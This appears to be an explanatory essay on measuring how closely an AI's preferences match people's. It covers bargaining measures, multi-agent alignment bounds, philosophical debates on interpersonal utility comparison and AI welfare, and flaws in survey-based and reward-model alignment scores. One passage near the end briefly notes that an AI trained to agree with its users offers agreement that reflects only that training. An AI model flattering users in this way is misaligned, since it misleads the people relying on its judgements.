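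Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, criticizes Axelrod's measure using games in which each party wants a different equilibrium. In one example without gambles, the two equilibria give the parties utilities of (4, 3) and (3, 4), and failing to agree gives them (1, 2). The rectangle has an area of 3 × 2 = 6, of which 1 is infeasible, so the conflict of interest is 1/6. If each party gains an extra action that could bring it a higher utility (6 for the first party, 5 for the second), but only when the other party accepts its own no-agreement utility, the conflict of interest rises to 10/15, or 2/3. Hausken objects that neither party could make the other accept such an outcome. Like range normalization, Axelrod's measure is sensitive to best outcomes that may be unattainable in practice.

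The measure also falls when failing to agree becomes worse for the parties. If failure gave them −2 and −1 in the original example, the rectangle would have an area of 30 and the conflict of interest would be 1/30. Hausken thinks the conflict of interest should rise, because when both parties have a lot to lose, each has more reason to expect the other to give in, and so to insist. If one party loses nothing by holding out, the other can see that it will hold out and gives in without a fight.

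The disagreement comes from using one word for two things. Two parties who both dread a disaster share an interest in avoiding it, which is also why a catastrophe at the bottom of both scales raised the Pearson correlation. But a small conflict of interest in Axelrod's sense doesn't mean the parties will avoid the disaster.

Axelrod expected more conflict of interest to make conflict more likely, other things being equal. Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, tested his measure in an experiment. It was a good predictor of how long bargainers took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree.

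*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports the results of two games from that study. In one, both players could get their maximum at once, so the conflict of interest was 0, and all 19 pairs reached an agreement. In the other, the conflict of interest was 0.22, and 4 of 19 pairs failed to agree. The difference is in the direction Axelrod expected, but it could be due to chance.

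### Do people bargain as if utilities were incomparable?

Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the Nash product, passes the rescaling test. If it describes how people bargain, changing the unit of one person's utility shouldn't change which agreement they reach. Testing this requires knowing the bargainers' utilities, which may not be proportional to money.

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this problem. Two players bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If the players failed to agree, both got nothing. Each player has only two possible results, so we can set their utilities to 0 and 1, and the utility of 40 tickets is then 0.4 whatever the prize is. Changing a player's prize only changes the unit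 of that player's utility, so Nash's solution predicts an equal split of the tickets for any pair of prizes.

In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Among the 8 pairs whose players knew only their own prize, the player with the smaller prize got 2.5 tickets fewer on average, which is close to an equal split. Among the 11 pairs whose players knew both prizes, that player got about 35 tickets more. A gap of 50 tickets would have given both players the same expected winnings, so the pairs who knew both prizes settled, on average, more than halfway from equal chances to equal expected winnings.

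The experiment in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* suggests that players reached near-equal splits by equalizing whatever quantity both could see. This is a simpler explanation than that people ignore units when they can't compare prizes. Players divided chips worth a few cents, and in some games each chip that player 2 gave up allowed player 1 to have two more. If utility is proportional to money over such small sums, Nash's solution predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. When players didn't know what the other's chips were worth, they mostly took 50 each, and the average gap was between 2 and 7 chips. A change of unit therefore seems to have affected the agreement even when players couldn't compare prizes.

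Later experiments support this explanation. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes one in which the prizes were chips with a cash value. Knowing how many chips the other player could win made little difference, but also knowing the cash value of those chips moved agreements towards equal winnings. In another experiment, with prizes of $20 and $5, the result depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. Roth and Schoumaker suspect that such information changes what people expect the other side to accept. It may also affect how often bargaining fails, since pairs disagreed more often when they weren't sure what the other player knew.

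People therefore do compare the two sides when they bargain, but in these experiments they compared dollars, not utilities. The results are evidence against using the Nash product to predict agreements, but they don't provide a common unit for a human's and an AI's utilities.

### Money as a common unit

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive, assumes a common unit. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors. Each can go to the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally.

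| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

We can write any such table as the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, in which the two payoffs in each cell add up to 0. In the common-payoff game, each vendor gets half the total profit in each cell. In the zero-sum game, each gets half of their own profit minus half of the other's. The best cell of the common-payoff game gives each vendor $340. If both play the zero-sum game well, vendor 1 gets $100 and vendor 2 gets −$100. Adding these gives $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. To get these amounts, vendor 1 takes the beach, makes $600, and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

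This split into a shared part and an opposed part fails the rescaling test, so it doesn't answer Turner's question. If we double vendor 2's numbers, the values become 430 and 330, and 330 on the new scale is only 165 on the old one. If we multiply vendor 2's numbers by more than 3, the calculation puts vendor 2 at the beach instead. Adding a separate constant to each vendor's numbers causes no such problem, so in Sen's classification the coco value requires unit comparability.

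Kalai and Kalai assume that utility is transferable: the players can make side payments, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them. This is reasonable for two businesses that care only about profit. Without side payments, Nash's solution has the vendors take turns at the beach if both would otherwise go there, and doubling one vendor's payoffs doesn't change this. A human and an AI could also pay each other, but calculating their coco value would require assuming that a dollar is worth the same to both.

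### When each person has their own AI

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to explain how well people do in games where each person hands their decisions to an AI agent and the agents then interact.

| Measure | What it describes | Passes the rescaling test? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its own person's | Yes |
| Individual capability | How well an agent serves its own preferences, given what the others do | Yes |
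| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | No |
| Collective capability | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium | No |

Individual alignment depends on a norm that the user chooses, and with the Euclidean norm it equals 1 minus the Pearson distance. Individual capability is Kosoy's formula with the agent's own utility in place of the human's. Both collective measures use the agents' total or average utility, so the agents' utilities must be in a common unit.

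In one example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. Both cars prefer the autobahn and dislike congestion, but Passenger 1 prefers the beach.

| Routes | Utilities of cars 1 and 2 | Utilities of passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Car 1 on the autobahn, car 2 by the beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1 by the beach, car 2 on the autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
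| Both by the beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

With the Euclidean norm, individual alignment is 0.24 for car 1 and 0.90 for car 2.

To calculate collective alignment, we first normalize each agent's utilities as before, then average them across agents. The average gives each agent a weight proportional to the size of its original utilities, such as their standard deviation. Collective alignment is 1 minus the agents' average distance from this combined utility function, using the same weights. With two agents, one of which has a share p of the total size, it comes to

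1 − 2p(1 − p) · √(2 − 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' utilities. The correlation between the two cars is 0.15, and their utilities are equally large, so p is 1/2 and their collective alignment is 0.35. Multiplying car 2's utilities by 10 raises this to 0.78, although neither car would choose differently. Two agents with exactly opposite preferences score 0 if their utilities are equally large, but 0.67 if one agent's are ten times as large as the other's.

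Sourbut and colleagues deliberately accept that rescaling each agent's utility separately can change their collective measures. They require these measures to stay the same only under changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes by total utility. However, separate rescaling does not change whether collective alignment equals 1, because it equals 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences.

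Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on Turner's question with him, proposed a score with a similar weakness. It is the highest total utility that any one outcome offers, minus the sum of each party's best possible utility. The score is 0 when some outcome is best for everyone and negative otherwise. Changing the units of a party's utility can't change whether the score is 0, but it can change how negative the score is.

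### Perfect alignment and the calibration condition

Even if every agent has exactly its own person's preferences, the agents may not choose what is best for the people as a group. In the earlier example, P's utilities for x and y were 1 and 0, and Q's were 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose each person has a perfectly aligned AI, and the two AIs choose the option with the higher total of their own utilities. If the AIs' utilities equal P's and Q's, they choose x, which is also the best option under relative utilitarianism. If the utilities of Q's AI are twice as large as Q's, they choose y by 1.6 to 1.4.

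Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for the people. Both x and y qualify. To guarantee the highest total utility for the people, they add a calibration condition, which requires the size of a person's utilities divided by the size of their agent's to be the same for every person-agent pair. Checking this requires knowing how large P's utilities are relative to Q's, an interpersonal comparison that Pareto optimality does not require.

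The units of the agents' utilities are also a problem, since an AI may have no welfare in the ordinary sense. Sourbut and colleagues respond that cooperating agents should at least reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and that some set of weights generally describes the outcome they settle on. Those weights might come from the agents' instructions or from the exchange rates between goods. We could therefore learn how the AIs trade off their interests by observing them, but this wouldn't show whether the trade-off is right for the people they serve.

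### Bounding the people's loss

The main theorem limits how far the people's average utility falls below the highest possible average. For n people, this loss is at most

(4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first part is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of person i's agent, mᵢ is the size of person i's utilities, and K depends on the choice of norm. The second part is the agents' own loss, converted to the people's units at a rate r. w* is the agents' highest possible average utility, w₀ is their average in their worst Nash equilibrium, wₑ is the lowest average they might get if they also make mistakes, and CC is their collective capability. R is a remainder for poor calibration, which can be set to 0 if the calibration condition holds or if the agents all have the same preferences.

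With one person and one agent, the formula needs no interpersonal comparison. R is 0 because there is nobody to calibrate against, and dividing both sides by the person's utility range gives a bound on normalized regret. With two or more people, multiplying one person's utilities by 1,000 makes that person's loss dominate both sides.

A second bound limits the gap that Stavrianos measured, which Sourbut and colleagues average over the players. This average gap is at most the product of K, the average size of the players' utilities, and 1 minus the players' collective alignment.

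High alignment scores don't guarantee a good result. If two people are in a prisoner's dilemma, agents perfectly aligned with them will be in one too, and without some way to cooperate they can lose nearly all the available utility. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical to each other. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number and both receive the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named it and an equal penalty for the other. Both players want the numbers to be high, but each gains by going slightly below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number allowed. As the range of numbers grows, collective alignment and the share of possible utility that the players lose both approach 1.

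Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The people's average utility rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds were looser in the larger games.

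These simulations drew the size of each person's utilities at random from between 0.5 and 1.5, so nobody's could be more than three times as large as anyone else's. The results therefore depend on an assumed common unit. In a separate set of 100,000 simulated games, Sourbut and colleagues varied the calibration directly. When the ratios between people's and agents' utilities were unequal, people could lose out even though every agent was perfectly aligned and the agents achieved their own highest total utility.

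## Whether attributing preferences to an AI already involves a comparison

All the scores for one human and one AI start from two utility functions, and so far we have assumed that an analyst can work out each of them separately. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that this is impossible, because an interpreter has to use their own beliefs and values as a standard to find out what someone else wants. This would relate the two parties' preferences to each other before anyone applies a formula. If that relation includes a common unit, scoring similarity requires interpersonal comparison after all.

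### Davidson's argument

Davidson's argument, which dates from 1986 and appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), begins with beliefs. Suppose a woman sincerely tells us that pollux is a dreaded disease and castor is its cure. We can take her to believe this only if we also take her to believe that at least one disease is curable, along with many ordinary truths about disease. Otherwise we would have no reason to think she had disease in mind. If she seems to flatly contradict herself, we start to doubt that we have understood her words. If the presence of a dog regularly causes her to hold some sentence true, our best first guess is that she believes what a dog would cause us to believe.

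Davidson thinks desires work the same way. If someone appears to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, we suspect that they changed their mind or that we misdescribed the options. We also presume that similar causes lead them and us to similar evaluations. Other evidence can override this presumption, so we may have to conclude that someone wants something we hate. But we can make sense of such a disagreement only against a background of agreement, and disagreements about general principles are usually harder to make sense of than ones about particular cases.

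Davidson concludes that each interpreter's own central values provide the basis for comparing people's interests. Interpreters don't choose these values to settle a dispute, so having this basis involves no moral judgement. In Davidson's example, a woman is selling a house that two people want, and she has to decide which of them wants it more. She doesn't need to adopt a principle of fairness before comparing the buyers' desires, because she has already fitted both into her own scheme to understand them at all.

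### Shared content without a common unit

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Davidson says that attributing attitudes to someone is not itself a comparative judgement. He also grants that we could explain the other person's behaviour just as well after arbitrarily rescaling their utilities.

Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, argues that the interpreter's standard makes three features of the other's preferences comparable, namely their role in the other's mind, their content and their structure, which includes consistency. We must also assume that these preferences have strengths, but only relative to the same agent's other preferences. In the running example, we must assume that AI A's catastrophe is the same event as the human's and that A's choices are reasonably consistent. Neither assumption distinguishes A's utilities from the same utilities multiplied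 by 1,000.

Davidson doesn't propose a formula for deriving the missing unit from the pressure towards agreement, but we can try one in which the interpreter chooses whichever rescaling of the other party's utilities fits their own most closely. Using the numbers in the original table, a human interpreter would count one unit of A's utility as 0.84 of a human unit. If A interpreted the human in the same way, it would count one human unit as 0.84 of its own, whereas the human's exchange rate implies 1.19. The two interpreters can agree on a rate only if their preferences are identical. The method also treats disagreement as weak preference. It counts one unit of AI B's utility as only 0.22 of a human unit, and it would make an AI whose preferences were uncorrelated with the human's look indifferent to everything.

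In *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rossi (2011) concludes that Davidson's argument fails to show that preferences must be comparable for interpretation to succeed. One problem is Barry Stroud's 1968 objection that arguments of this kind show at most what we have to believe. A defender of Davidson could retreat to a more modest version, which Rossi thinks can still justify our beliefs about whose preferences are stronger, given a certain view of justification. Even if it does, an agreement score doesn't use those beliefs.

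### When charity changes the score

Agreement scores depend on shared content, since pairing u(b) with w(b) makes sense only if b is the same outcome for both parties. Philosophers call the policy of interpreting others as mostly right and reasonable "charity", and AI B shows how much it can affect a score. B's utilities are the human's with the numbers for a and b swapped, so a charitable interpreter might decide that B shares all the human's preferences and has mixed up the two descriptions. B's correlation with the human would then be 1 instead of 0.22, and an AI that would accept a catastrophe to avoid b would look perfectly aligned.

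An analyst can test this by asking B what would happen under each description, before looking at how B ranks them. Davidson would object that we can't settle what someone means before we settle what they want, since the same evidence bears on both. That is true, but the more evidence we have about B's beliefs, the less we have to assume that B agrees with us.

Davidson doubted that conversation alone could provide this evidence for a machine. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer passes if an interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. Davidson argued that good answers show that the computer has the language's syntax right, but not that it means anything by them. To show that it does, an interpreter would have to observe which things in the world they share cause its responses. By this standard, a robot choosing between two parcels is easier to interpret than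 a language model choosing between two written descriptions.

Someone might go further and deny that AI systems have preferences at all. The utility function would then only summarize and predict behaviour, and fitting it would involve even less comparison between minds.

### Feelings as a source of the unit

The philosopher Williams believes that the strengths of different people's desires really are comparable, and asks what could make them so. Choices alone can't, because they don't fix the scale of a person's utilities. Williams considers also requiring desires to be reasonable. It would be unreasonable for someone's slight preference for granary bread over white to be as strong as their preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death. This requirement limits how far an interpreter can stretch a person's utilities.

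An interpreter who aims to make each person as reasonable as possible can attribute the wrong desires to them. Bob hates nearly everything and always picks the least bad option, while his counterpart Bob* loves nearly everything and picks the best. They make the same choices on the same evidence, so the interpreter would attribute the same desires to both. Williams solves this by adding facts about how pleasant or unpleasant things feel to each of them, and a principle that the strength of such a feeling should match the strength of the desire.

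The unit therefore comes from feelings, and Williams assumes that their intensities are comparable between people, which a sceptic about comparison would reject. In support, Williams can cite a psychological theory that treats these feelings as sensations of the body's inner state, such as heart rate and hormone levels, so that everyone's feelings fall within the same space. An AI without such a body would need some other basis for comparison, and we would first have to know whether it feels anything.

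### Imagining being someone else

John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow looked for a common scale in what economists call extended preferences. These rank combinations of a person and a situation, so that someone might prefer being Ira in situation x to being Jill in situation y. If such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can represent them with a single function V and set

u(x) = V(Ira, x) and w(y) = V(Jill, y)

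Any rescaling of V changes u and w by the same multiplier and constant, so both their levels and their units become comparable. The result doesn't depend on who does the ranking as long as everyone has the same V. Harsanyi thought they would if they knew enough about what causes people's preferences.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks whose preference V is supposed to represent. Whether Ira is better off than Jill shouldn't depend on what a bystander happens to prefer. The bystander might also prefer to be Jill because her life is nobler, even though it is worse for her. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* calls this the "wrong kind of preference" problem. We could tell the bystander to consider only how well off Ira and Jill are, but then the bystander's preference would depend on a judgement about who is better off, so it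 couldn't be the basis for that judgement.

Another problem is that the bystander couldn't acquire some attributes without becoming someone else. Davidson found questions about being someone else unintelligible, such as whether he would have written *The Magic Flute* or been a philosopher if he were Mozart. A defender can reply that we do imagine other people's lives, often well enough to act on. This is reasonable for two people who want the same house, but nobody knows how to imagine being a language model, or whether there is anything to imagine.

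### Hausman and the zero-one rule

Hausman criticizes the view that a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied. On this view, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they feel about it. He asks how we could compare the extent to which two people's preferences are satisfied.

From rankings alone, we can tell only whether someone is at the top of their ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options below each person's position doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options, and there are infinitely many once we include gambles. But Hausman argues that if each person's preferences have a bounded cardinal representation, the only right method of comparison is the zero-one rule, which is range normalization over everything the person has conceived of.

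Hausman's argument for the rule is that if Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, none of their preferences are satisfied to any extent, so neither can be lower than the other. Claiming that Jill's bottom is lower would require an idea of utility other than preference satisfaction. Other defenders of the rule appeal to fairness instead.

Hausman does not recommend the rule for moral decisions. The rule implies that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off than less imaginative people in the same circumstances, because they are further from the top of their own scale. He takes such results as a reason to reject the view that welfare is preference satisfaction.

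Williams's example also counts against the zero-one rule, which matches people's best and worst outcomes. Over a week, Ann comes to hate nearly everything and her counterpart Ann* comes to love nearly everything, until their utilities have exactly the same pattern. The rule gives them the same score for going running, although Ann* wants to run much more. Hausman could answer that the rule is meant to measure how far the world matches each woman's preferences, not how strongly she feels. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails. She adds that if a theory of welfare had to give ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too.

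Suppose the five outcomes in the running example were everything the human and AI B could conceive of. The catastrophe is at 0 on the human's range-normalized scale and at 0.7 on B's, so by Hausman's rule it would satisfy B's preferences better than the human's. This comparison of levels requires no further measurement, but it doesn't show that B would be better off unless welfare is preference satisfaction. In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, one commenter objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. The same condition applies to an AI, and fitting a utility function to its choices doesn't show that the AI meets it.

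### Is there a fact to discover?

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes underdetermined comparisons from indeterminate ones. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent both with it and with an incompatible alternative. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which is true.

List compares attributing utilities to translating speech. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. We could translate this as "Rabbit!" or as "Undetached rabbit part!", with suitable adjustments to the rest of our translation, and no observation of the speaker would show which is right. Observation leaves utilities open in a similar way, even if we add evidence such as facial expressions, heartbeat and brain activity. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10 and assume that each unit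 of utility affects their facial expression a tenth as much, we predict the same expressions as before.

To choose between these hypotheses, we need to assume that the same outward signs mean the same utility in everyone. Harsanyi defended this assumption as good scientific method, because it would be gratuitous to posit a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every observable way. Davidson replied that we have no reason to posit either a difference or a similarity. Rossi (2006) agrees that we can explain two people's behaviour just as well without assuming anything about how their utilities compare.

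List doesn't need the assumption to be true. Translators manage despite Quine's problem because they have conventions, and people can also compare utilities by convention. They could treat the same outward signs as evidence of the same utility, or count certain conditions, such as severe deprivation, as equally bad for everyone. Rossi's objection shows that such conventions aren't discoveries, which List accepts. He claims only that we can make non-arbitrary comparisons.

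These conventions are easiest to accept for people who resemble each other. A language model has no heartbeat, and it learned to write about pleasure and pain from people's descriptions of them. If it describes a task as agonizing, the word is much weaker evidence of pain than it would be from a person. We could still adopt a convention for AI, but we would have to defend it on moral grounds.

### Agreement without comparability

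People who know each other well often agree about which of them cares more, and this seems to be evidence that there is a fact about who does. The economist Ian Little argued that we can sensibly call a man habitually miserable, meaning more miserable than people usually are. If everyone who knew him thought so, it would be nonsense to suggest that he might secretly be the happiest of men.

Narens and Luce showed that two people could agree fully without any true comparability. They also considered a richer kind of question, in which the two people judge which of two pairs of gifts would bring them more joint benefit. If joint benefit is the sum of their utilities, agreeing on these answers determines each person's model of the other's utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, which leaves the unit and the zero open. In at least one process by which people might adjust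 their models, the final models depend on the initial ones.

Narens and Luce propose a test with three people, in which each pair independently agrees on how their utilities compare. If Ann and Ben agree that one unit of Ann's utility is worth two of Ben's, and Ben and Cem agree that one of Ben's is worth three of Cem's, then Ann and Cem should agree that one of Ann's is worth six of Cem's. Narens and Luce predict that the three ratios usually won't be consistent. They report no experiment, but mention the common experience of introducing two friends who seemed sure to get on and finding that they don't.

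Failing the test would be good evidence that pairs of people settle on their own conventions, though misjudgements could also cause a failure. Passing would show less, because three people who all used range normalization would pass automatically. Little's argument is persuasive for rough comparisons between people, but it relies partly on knowing how we would feel if we looked and behaved like the man in question. We have no such knowledge of an AI. If developers have trained an AI to agree with its users, its agreement about whose preference is stronger is evidence only of that training.

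### An AI's preferences and its welfare

An AI's utility function can be used to predict what the AI will do, or someone might take it as a measure of how well things are going for the AI. Agreement scores and normalized regret require only the first use. AI A's correlation with the human is 0.84 whether or not A has an inner life, and the disputes about extended preferences, the zero-one rule and indeterminacy cannot change that figure.

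Welfare comparisons between a human and an AI matter if the AI has welfare and its interests conflict with the human's. Suppose the human's welfare runs from −1 to 1 and the AI's from −r to r, where 0 is neutral for both. A policy that lowers the human's welfare by 0.1 and raises the AI's by 0.5r increases total welfare only if r is more than 0.2. Two analysts could agree on every choice the human and the AI would make and still disagree about r. A developer who avoids the question by minimizing only the human's regret in effect sets r to 0.

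If welfare consists of experiences, estimating r requires observable signs of how intense those experiences are. Researchers who compare animal species use signs such as neuron counts and behaviour, and they rely on the species having similar nervous systems and a shared evolutionary history. An AI has neither, so a given amount of information processing in a chip might not correspond to the same intensity of experience as in a brain. Unlike animals, some AI systems can describe their own states in words, but these descriptions will be useful only if researchers find a way to check them.

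*Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, a post on an online forum, suggests that comparability is a matter of degree. Two functionally identical minds, such as two copies of the same AI, are fully comparable because each state of one maps onto a state of the other. For minds that differ, we can imagine changing one into the other in small steps and estimating how much each step changes the unpleasantness of an experience. If one step adds between 1 and 4 units and the next removes between 1 and 3, the total change is between −2 and +3. Two more such steps widen the range to between −4 and +6. Between a human and a language model, there might be so many steps that the range is too wide to rule anything out. Someone could reply that the comparison is then very uncertain but still has a true answer, which brings back List's question of whether there is a fact to discover.

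Some decisions need much less than an exact unit. In the example above, we only need to know whether r is above or below 0.2. And if a change would benefit both the human and the AI, it is enough to judge separately that each would be better off than before.

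## Checking published alignment scores for hidden assumptions

Few published alignment scores start from a utility function for each party. Most report something simpler, such as how closely a chatbot's survey answers match a country's, or how often a reward model agrees with human raters. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment broadly enough to cover all of these. One function maps the AI to a point in an "alignment space", another does the same for the human target, and alignment depends on the distance between the two points. A score's designer chooses both functions and the distance measure, and any of these choices can introduce a comparison between people that nobody has measured.

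### Seven steps

| Step | What to establish | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Whether the score measures similarity, the human's loss, or a trade-off between parties | The text draws conclusions about harm or welfare from a similarity score |
| 2. People | Whose preferences the score uses | "Human values" turns out to mean a few raters, or another AI |
| 3. Elicitation | Whether the data are gambles, choices, ratings or survey answers | Rewording the questions changes the score |
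| 4. Outcomes | What is on the list, and how much each item counts | Dropping or duplicating an item changes which AI comes out ahead |
| 5. Rescaling | Whether the score passes the rescaling test | Stretching one party's scale changes the score |
| 6. Combination | How many people's numbers become one | Multiplying one person's numbers changes the verdict for the group |
| 7. Interpretation | What a value such as 0.8 implies | Nobody says what guessing, or another human, would score |

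The claim comes first because it determines which later failures matter. For example, a score that fails only at step 6 can still help one person choose an assistant.

A paper can fail at step 1 even if its mathematics is sound. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) points out that alignment work tends to assume a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values, an assumption philosophers increasingly doubt.

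For step 3, a large sample doesn't rule out bias. Rodemann and colleagues list biases that don't shrink as the sample grows, such as people's tendencies to agree with whatever a question states and to pick the first or last answer. They also cite a 2024 study in which people's preferences during conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey.

The list of outcomes in step 4 will never be complete because, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) notes, nobody can enumerate every use and output of a general-purpose model. The list is therefore a sample, and a reader should ask who selected the outcomes and how.

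### Surveys with ordered answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with the US public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. For a question with N answers, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns the model's distribution of answers into the public's. Moving all the probability from one answer to the next costs 1. The overall score is the average over questions. For ten groups of Americans defined by income or political ideology, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.83.

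This formula contains no utilities, but it does contain a scale, because Santurkar and colleagues number the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose everyone in a population answers "agree" on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that always answers "strongly agree" scores 0.67, and so does one that always answers "disagree". If we treat the gap between "agree" and "disagree" as twice as wide as the other two, the scores become 0.75 and 0.5. The survey doesn't show which spacing is right.

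The numbering also assumes that an answer means the same thing whoever gives it. One person may say "strongly agree" about anything they mildly favour, while another says it only about matters of conscience. This resembles an interpersonal comparison, although it concerns how people use words rather than how much utility they get.

### Surveys with unordered answers

Anthropic researchers extended the method to many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Their score for a question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which *CultureBank* (2024) writes out as

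√[½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M)]

Here P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. D(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(x)·log[P(x)/M(x)] over the answers x.

In one question, people chose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If we treat these as the only two answers and use base-2 logarithms, the model's score is 0.55 for the US and 0.22 for Russia. With natural logarithms, the same data give 0.62 and 0.35, so readers need to know the base before comparing scores from two papers. Durmus and colleagues' main finding is a pattern across countries rather than a single score. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

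This distance ignores the order of the answers, so it doesn't require assuming a spacing between them. But if everyone in a country strongly agrees, a model that always answers "agree" scores 0, the same as one that always answers "strongly disagree". Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance to avoid this. A designer has to either assume a spacing or ignore that some answers are closer than others.

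*Mind the Gap* (2026), a more recent study of Asian public opinion, reports both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Hellinger compares the square roots of the probabilities and, like Jensen-Shannon, ignores the order of the answers. If the two measures agree, the result doesn't depend on which of them we use, but both could miss differences that depend on the order of the answers.

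### Matching a population and agreeing with its members

All these scores compare a model with a population's distribution of answers. Matching that distribution is different from agreeing with the people in the population. Suppose 70% of them answer yes to a question and 30% answer no.

| How the model answers | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon score (base 2) | Chance of matching a random person |
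|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.70 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Yes half the time | 0.80 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Yes 70% of the time | 1 | 1 | 58% |

A model that flips a coin agrees with fewer people than one that always sides with the majority, but it scores higher. This may help explain a strange result in Santurkar and colleagues' data. OpenAI's ada, a small model not trained on human feedback, had the highest score of the nine models for all ten income and ideology groups. The much more capable text-davinci-003, which typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Ada was also the only model whose answers generally didn't get closer to a group's when the prompt described that group, so its high scores are weak evidence that it captured anyone's opinions.

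For surveys, the rescaling test is to change the model's temperature. When the temperature of the model in the table that answers yes 70% of the time is lowered from 1 to 0.25, it answers yes 97% of the time. Its Wasserstein score drops from 1 to 0.73, although it still favours the same answer. This drop is correct if the score is meant to describe how the model's answers vary, but if the score is meant to describe what the model favours, it fails step 5.

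An alignment score also depends on the prompt, so it applies only to the model with the prompt that was used. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. About 31% of Russians gave that answer. Asking questions in Russian, however, didn't bring the model's answers closer to Russians' than to Americans'.

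Both papers count how many people gave each answer, although Santurkar and colleagues apply the polls' weights to correct for sampling bias. This requires no common unit of utility, but it gives someone with a passing opinion as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on the question. It also treats each question separately, so a model could match the public on every question while combining views that hardly anyone holds together.

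Santurkar and colleagues handle step 7 better than most. They scored 60 demographic groups against the whole US public in the same way as the models, and every group was closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. They also warn developers not to treat the score as a target, since a model that matched people's opinions perfectly would match their prejudices too.

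### Reward-model accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks as the human raters did. This is a ranking score, and when there are no ties, Kendall's tau over the same pairs is twice the accuracy minus 1. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used four public reward models whose scores on RewardBench, a benchmark from 2024, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. If we read these scores as percentages of pairs, the lowest and highest correspond to tau values of 0.31 and 0.82. The baseline also matters, since guessing gets 50% on pairs but only 25% when the task is to pick the best of four answers.

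A reward model's accuracy at predicting choices passes the rescaling test, and for one rater it involves no comparison between people. With many raters, accuracy has the usual problems of pooled choices. For example, if raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, no reward model can predict more than 70% of their individual choices.

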